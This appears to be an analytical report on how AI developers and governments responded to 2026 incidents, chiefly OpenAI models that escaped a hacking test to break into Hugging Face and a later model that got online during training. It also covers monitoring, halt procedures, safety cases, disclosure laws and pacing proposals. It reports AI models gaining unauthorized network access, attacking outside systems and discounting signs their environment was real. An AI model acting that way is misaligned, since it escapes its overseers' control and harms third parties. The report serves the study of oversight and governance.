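| Late July | | Began a two-week pause in some training |
| August 7 | Tests could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra | Tightened security and paused some work on Astra |
| September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 |
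| November 18 | | Published its rules for training, staff use and release |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI took four more days to determine that its own models were responsible.

The May warning failed because nobody with the power to act on it understood it. One team had seen the unauthorized internet access, but other people handled the July outage, and OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know the earlier activity was significant. The pressure to change never reached the gatekeepers, so this wasn't resistance in Lewin's sense.

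On June 27, staff looked into an alert, traced it to the models and decided to let the test run. This mistake is probably easier to make in a hacking test, because a model probing systems it shouldn't touch looks a lot like a model doing its assignment. Stopping the test would also have had an immediate and obvious downside. Schein's account of disconfirmation fits reasonably well. The staff received the bad news, but to take it seriously they would have had to accept that the test's isolation didn't work.

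The test also had less protection than OpenAI's products did. Reduced safeguards are normal in such tests, but OpenAI also didn't monitor them, because it had focused its monitoring on large training runs and staff use, which it considered riskier. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test with the setup that ChatGPT customers get. It also found that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. So in July OpenAI already had much of the protection it needed, but hadn't applied it to the test.

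OpenAI had already changed how its staff could use a long-running model after an internal trial of it went wrong, but those failures did not change how another group at the company tested different models. OpenAI published its account of how it had fixed the problems from the trial on July 20, the same day it linked its models to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How much the intrusion changed

Accidents are a standard example of what causes unfreezing, when an organization becomes open to changing its habits, and OpenAI's behavior after July 20 seems to fit. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, which trains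 a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, for the latest models it meant to release. The company moved staff to security and alignment work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Monitoring became a running expense as well. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by whatever it monitors, though this varies a lot from job to job. That isn't 20% of everything the company owns. But if a developer with a fixed supply of computers monitored all its work at that rate, it would have $1/1.2$, or about 83%, left for the work itself. A research team would notice the loss of a sixth of its computing. This bill also doesn't end when the pause does, so in a year when nothing goes wrong somebody will probably propose to cut it. (Reforms that follow accidents often fade.)

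The alternative explanation for OpenAI's tighter security is its upcoming model, Astra. On August 7, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework had required safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even one the company never plans to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development and paused internal work that fell short of the stricter requirements, as the framework required. OpenAI would therefore have had to tighten its security in August even without the Hugging Face intrusion.

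The dates and the scope of each measure help to separate the two causes:

- **The training pause** began in late July, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, which was before the Astra finding. OpenAI itself ties this pause to the intrusion.
- **Monitoring of tests** now covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or evaluation. Sol never had a Critical rating, so the rule for Critical models can't explain this.
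- **Monitoring of all other work in which Astra uses tools** dates from August 7 and follows from the Astra finding.
- **The hold on the largest training run** could have come from either cause, and OpenAI's announcement names both.

The intrusion seems to have prompted the quickest and broadest changes, and the Astra finding explains some of the strictest. The two weren't wholly separate. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Sabin reports that a model from the same family misused OpenAI's own systems during another test on July 19. OpenAI may have learned the same thing from the tests and the accident.

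The comparison is also some evidence that written rules help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI took burdensome action on Astra because of an uncertain test result, without a victim or scandal to prompt it. For the failures in May and June, OpenAI had no comparably clear rule about when to stop, and it acted only after there was a victim.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to the danger or to the consequences it faced. By July 24, AI executives were demanding more details of the attack, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without saying when. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. None of this pressure existed in May. If the models had broken into an obscure system whose owner never noticed, OpenAI would have had the same evidence about its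 models but far less reason to hurry. Because the effect of the intrusion can't be separated from the effect of the publicity, the safest conclusion is that developers change their practices after a public accident that harms another party. The evidence on private near misses suggests that those don't prompt the same change.

Anthropic and Meta provide a rough comparison. After the Hugging Face attack, both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links these incidents to testing by an outside security firm, Irregular. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models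 had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI into a training pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make a pause necessary. That was a bold claim to make about three weeks after it first disclosed incidents of its own. Anthropic's incidents arguably called for a smaller response, since the models hadn't needed to break out of anything and the damage drew less attention. But if an incident were enough to make a company change its practices, we would expect Anthropic's to have changed more between July and August. Its main organizational response came in September, when Amodei promised outside evaluators much deeper access.

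### The September escape

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Of the incidents OpenAI had disclosed, this was the first to take place after the August reforms. Kahn notes that the dozens of others all dated from July 20 or earlier.

OpenAI was much better at noticing the behavior this time. Its monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. In the spring, the company had taken about eight weeks after the first sighting to respond seriously.

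OpenAI was less successful at stopping the model, which took 2.5 hours, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. In August OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin, and the rule was at best still becoming routine. If it wasn't, a model in training can reach the internet without triggering OpenAI's most urgent procedure, which is also concerning.

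OpenAI conceded that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It then stopped all internal use of its most capable models, including training and evaluation, until October 1. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident five days later. The July pause had covered only one kind of training on models meant for release. This time OpenAI went eleven days without its best models, a real sacrifice for an AI developer, even though nobody had found a victim.

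The change was incomplete in the sense that a model still escaped after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation. But the escape doesn't show that staff had slipped back into old habits. Models keep getting better at finding weaknesses, so a company that holds its security steady becomes less secure over time. Lewin's account of practice returning to its old level doesn't consider this. OpenAI may have improved its security and still fallen short because the level it needed had also risen.

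The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor measure of security. Better monitoring finds more escapes, so a company that looks hard for them will seem less secure than one that doesn't. There may have been other escapes in September that OpenAI hadn't found or hadn't reported. Kahn mentions a claim by Transluce that an OpenAI model may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. It is more useful to measure how long a company takes to notice an escape, stop it and report it. OpenAI had clearly improved on two of these three measures.

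### Halting a job and making the case to start one

The rules OpenAI published in November address the slow stop. A central system now cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. If the central system fails, the models' output also stops.

That removes a restraint, as Lewin recommended. An employee who wants to stop a job no longer has to find its owner or work out how to shut it down. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order to stop. On June 27 the staff on duty never gave it, so a faster switch wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's August changes address that failure more directly. They include clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. The disclosure policy may help too. Any employee can propose an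 incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Someone who sees what the team saw in late May now has a recognized way to raise it, though a junior employee may still hesitate to hold up a run that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for.

A bigger change, if it lasts, is that OpenAI has begun to ask for reasons to continue a training run as well as reasons to stop one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and they trace the practice to other safety-critical industries. On September 28, during its second pause, OpenAI applied the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to write structured safety documentation, covering technical safeguards, operations and incident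 investigation, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

A simple safety case for a training run might make three claims:

1. The model can't reach outside systems. The evidence could be that OpenAI's strongest models have tried to get out and failed.
2. If it does get out, staff will find out quickly. The evidence could be past alerts and drills.
3. Staff will then stop it before it does serious harm. The evidence could be the time that earlier halts took.

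On September 20, the claim about isolation turned out to be false, the claim about detection held up, and the claim about stopping was doubtful. In June, nobody had to write down why it was safe to continue. A written case shows which part of the argument has to change before the run restarts, though it doesn't prevent such a failure.

A second barrier can add less protection than it seems to if the same flaw defeats both. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together only 1% of the time. But if one hidden flaw defeats both, they can fail together as often as 10% of the time, in which case the second barrier adds nothing. A capable model that is looking for a way out will tend to find such a flaw. After September, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent. This is the right approach, but its tests have to establish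 whether the layers really are independent.

OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to foresee. In September it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November it had added safety cases to its rules, and it said it would stop training or withhold a release if the evidence fell short of its standard. OpenAI sets that standard, writes most of the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. A board committee oversees these decisions, but no outside body can reject one. Both of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, and it has not yet delayed a major training run solely because the safety case was unconvincing.

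## Governments: disclosure laws and pressure against restrictions

No outside body can make OpenAI stop a training run when its safety case is weak. Laws in California, New York and the European Union fill a small part of this gap, mostly by requiring developers to publish how they handle severe risks and to follow what they publish. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6, but the Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to lift limits on how the military could use Claude.

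### What California's law requires

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

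The law deals with catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by helping with weapons such as biological ones, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework for these risks and follow it
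- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months

Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents. Only large developers face fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

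New York's RAISE Act uses the same two size tests and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *NY RAISE Act*, 2026). The state is still setting up enforcement. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration for developers on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) adds that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

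The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can fine developers from August 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these regimes, finds that whistleblower protections are common but missing from RAISE.

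| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force; signing the Code is optional |
| Usual size of model covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

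### From company policy to legal duty

SB 53 made it a legal duty to publish safety frameworks, which leading developers already did. In its findings, the legislature described published frameworks as an industry best practice but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened the working group whose recommendations SB 53 follows. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) calls the new bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. The law was probably easier to pass because the largest companies had little to change, which in Lewin's terms means the restraining forces were weak.

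The laws also influenced the companies. Anthropic says the public but nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap borrow from the transparency approach it had championed for legislation.

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains voluntary, and OpenAI says it may go beyond what the law requires and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds.

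The legal document does contain some real commitments. OpenAI says it will not deploy a covered model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it first adds enough safeguards. Because SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, California could sue OpenAI for ignoring this rule. But OpenAI uses its own "holistic judgment" to decide what level is acceptable, and says only that it "may" ask outside experts for advice. A court would therefore find it hard to rule that OpenAI had broken the commitment.

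The EU Code seems to have widened the list of risks OpenAI considers. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which isn't in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The framework sets out three levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

Anthropic also has a separate legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Nathan Calvin criticized as weaker than the company's voluntary policy. Having two documents can reduce a company's legal risk. If it promises in its legal framework to have two outside groups test every model and then uses only one, it risks a fine, but the risk is smaller if the promise appears only in a voluntary policy. A law that punishes broken promises therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less, at least in the document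 the law covers.

A company can leave its strictest promises out of the framework that SB 53 requires, but the law partly guards against the company lying about keeping them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them, wherever they appear, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### What the law adds

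Disclosure laws most clearly add a minimum standard for public reporting. Google and xAI each released a leading model in 2025 without a safety report and published one weeks later. A large developer that did this today with a covered model would violate California's SB 53. Calling the release "experimental", as Google did, probably wouldn't excuse the developer, because the law exempts only models given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. Both companies were publishing reports on time by November 2025, after SB 53 passed but before it took effect. They may have been preparing for the law or responding to earlier criticism.

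Incident reporting adds less than one might expect, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets the threshold for such a risk at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it happens outside tests designed to produce that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

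The intrusion at Hugging Face might not have met any of these criteria. OpenAI's models escaped and broke into another company, but nobody was hurt. One could argue that the models deceived OpenAI, since the evaluation was meant to measure hacking and not deception, but a company's lawyers would have a decent argument against reporting it. Even if a company did file a report, the public wouldn't see it, because California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws. From 2027, California will publish only anonymous summaries.

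The protection for whistleblowers may matter more. A covered employee can report evidence of a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the developer can't forbid or punish this. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

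These rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, although others keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. The rules would have given the OpenAI team that saw models reach the internet in May 2026 another way to report it. But OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models about eight weeks later, so a quarterly report to directors could easily have come too late.

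### A fine worth minutes of computing

The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales, for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold. It is a far smaller share for the leading developers. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of that spending.

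Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $20 million by waiting a week to finish the tests its framework requires. If it launched on time and paid one maximum fine of $1 million, it would still be $19 million better off. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, which is enough to change the decision if a fine is at all likely.

The attorney general can seek a fine for each violation of SB 53, so repeated violations would cost more. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might expose internal documents, which I suspect most companies fear more than the fine. If so, SB 53 works mainly through embarrassment, as Karnofsky expected the voluntary policies to do, but with the difference that the state can sue.

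The prosecutor first has to find out about the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

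### Models below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 doesn't treat such models as frontier models. Anthropic must still have a framework if it has trained even one larger model, but the law doesn't require it to apply that framework to the smaller models or publish risk assessments for them.

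The statute counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, but that doesn't obviously bring these models back within its scope. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the company's figure already includes both.

The totals could still differ in one case, where a company counts only the operations used since its last release. Suppose a company trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and uses 2 × 10²⁵ more to turn it into a product. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. If the company then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve that product, the new version has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model under the statute. Counting only the operations since the last release would give 2 × 10²⁵. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out this way of counting, though nothing suggests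 that Anthropic used it.

Its most dangerous models may be covered anyway. One commenter replying to backslashN noted that "most" means Mythos and Fable could still exceed the threshold. That is a guess outsiders can't check, because developers usually keep their training computation secret from competitors. This secrecy also makes it hard for regulators to know which developers the law covers.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned soon after SB 53 passed that more efficient training could put risky models below the law's compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging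 Face incident outside regulation. A lower threshold alone might not have changed that, because the law defines an incident so narrowly.

It would also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold makes up for only

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

of progress. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as at computing. That would follow the danger more closely, but it would make coverage depend on the ambiguous tests that developers already struggle to interpret. A company can at least add up its operations before it starts training.

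SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature would need to act to make any update.

### Trust, and the means to verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, defends SB 53's modest start. Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. It lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims.

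The report finds that much still depends on how California implements the law. Officials must decide which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incident reports. They also need a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents, and they must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The argument for starting with evidence is sound, but SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or order an audit. A developer's framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to use any. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic gave it access, which SB 53 wouldn't have required.

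Expertise is also scarce, and regulators and developers draw on the same small group of people. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report's findings.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

Federal policy has been less favorable to restrictions. Explaining its weaker safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that governments had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to win much support at the federal level. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was defending its own retreat. But its dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head the same week, showed how much a restriction could hurt a developer.

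Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

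In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) summarizes the government's argument that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The argument has some force, because a commander needs to know that software will work in the middle of an operation, and it is odd for a private company to decide which lawful things an army may do. But the Pentagon could have met this concern by not renewing a contract. The designation went further and also stopped contractors from building Claude into Pentagon systems.

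On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's action under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company argues the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. Anthropic also argues that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation of the company. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed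 rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

The dispute shows that Anthropic's two prohibitions were binding, since the company kept them even though it lost a major customer as a result. In the same week, it dropped its promise to pause development, though no customer had asked it to. One possible reason for the difference is that the prohibitions affected one buyer, while a pause would have stopped the whole business.

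The designation makes it riskier for other developers to impose any restriction that a government customer dislikes. The Pentagon objected to limits on use, so the designation doesn't directly discourage testing models or protecting their weights. But it could discourage safeguards that block hacking requests, since a military customer may want that kind of help.

State law offers little protection against this pressure. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Federal law can also preempt it, so Congress could replace California's minimum requirements with weaker ones.

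## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development together

State disclosure laws don't limit how fast a company may develop its models. In 2026, employees and then chief executives of competing companies asked for limits that would apply to all of them. Developers often give competition as their reason for not slowing down, and these proposals were the most direct attempt yet to remove that obstacle. Anthropic also delayed some of its own work without waiting for an agreement.

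### From an employees' letter to a plan for legislation

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such research. They didn't ask any company to slow down, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

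Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face intrusion had shown how a group of misaligned models could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believed that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

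His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed that development should slow down, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave more cautious support, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

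In his November essay, Amodei outlined a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the models would have to pass outside testing. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help improve future ones. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

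A government could slow development by capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or by blocking new models until their safeguards catch up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers caps in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland expects that blocking models would lead to endless disputes over whether a given model is safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is immature. The experience with ambiguous tests supports Lifland, though a regulator enforcing a cap would have to distinguish computing power used for research from computing power used to serve customers.

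### A referee, and permission to cooperate

In July the three chief executives favored different oversight bodies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, like the US aviation regulator. Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, similar to the one for American stockbrokers. It would start with voluntary reviews before release and might later decide which models could be sold. Hassabis's body could probably start soonest, but at first it would have no power over a company that ignored it.

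The companies could also agree among themselves to wait, but antitrust law makes this risky. Competitors who jointly delay a product restrict its supply, and US courts condemn some agreements to restrict supply without considering their benefits. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause of the sort Anthropic had raised. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that Congress could exempt safety cooperation, as it already exempts the sharing of cybersecurity information. Antitrust agencies could also promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research before objecting to it.

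In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman gave critics some support by saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. Developers can admit evaluators or publish research without an exemption, but it is much less clear that two rivals can promise each other not to train a larger model before March. This worry also predates the September essay, since *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on it. A narrow exemption would address both the critics' suspicion and the developers' worry. It could cover only published agreements about specific delays, with a government official present at the talks so that executives don't start discussing prices.

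### How much Anthropic's delay delays

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first phase of training, from November to January. This is separate from its pause on general releases. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models.

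Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's group projects that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it considers this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so it can still make much of the progress it would have made in those six weeks.

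The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to one model after another. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated its effect. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | Delay projected by Lifland | Delay projected by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days for superintelligence |
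| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days for superintelligence |

Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

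Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic is giving up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining other models and now needed its computers for later stages of their training. That is possible. Still, the forecasts cover only when capabilities arrive. If Anthropic's model weights are harder to steal in January than in November, the pause will have done some good even if capabilities arrive no later.

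### A game between two companies

A simple game illustrates the collective action problem: two companies each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or proceed. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for one company, counting both profit and safety. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 4 | 0 |
| Company proceeds | 5 | 2 |

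If the rival waits, the company gets 5 by proceeding and 4 by waiting. If the rival proceeds, the company gets 2 by proceeding and nothing by waiting. The company therefore proceeds in either case, and so does the rival. Each gets 2, though each would have gotten 4 if both had waited.

Now suppose a company that proceeds alone gets only 3, perhaps because customers distrust it. It now prefers to wait if its rival does. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to the rival waiting. Waiting is better when

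$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

**Letters** can change what companies believe about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In the second game, if the letter raises each company's estimate of $q$ from 50% to 70%, both should wait. In the first game, changing beliefs doesn't help, because proceeding is the better choice whatever the rival does. A letter would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making researchers likely to leave a company that raced ahead.

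**Verification** gives companies a better basis for their beliefs about rivals and can shorten a cheater's advantage. If a waiting company in the first game discovers its rival's training run a third of the way through and then proceeds too, the rival gets 5 for a third of the time and 2 for the rest, an average of 3. The company that waited averages about 1.3 instead of 0. Waiting first is then worthwhile if $q$ exceeds 40%. This assumes that the late starter can catch up and that evaluators may tell one company what another is doing. The current agreements with embedded evaluators give the companies a lot of control over what the evaluators disclose.

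**Law** can change the payoffs directly. With a penalty of 3 for proceeding, a company in the first game gets 2 by proceeding alone and −1 if both proceed. Waiting is then best whatever the rival does. But a regulator has to catch violations. If it catches a fraction $d$ of them, the expected penalty is $3d$, and waiting is always best only if $d$ is above two-thirds. Between one-third and two-thirds, a company should wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will. A weakly enforced law would therefore still need letters and verification to support it. (California's and New York's laws contain no penalty of this kind, because they don't forbid anyone to proceed.)

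A company could also wait alone without risking the worst payoff for long. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. Irving doubts that a promise to pause only if others do is necessarily easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing.

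### Companies that would rather race

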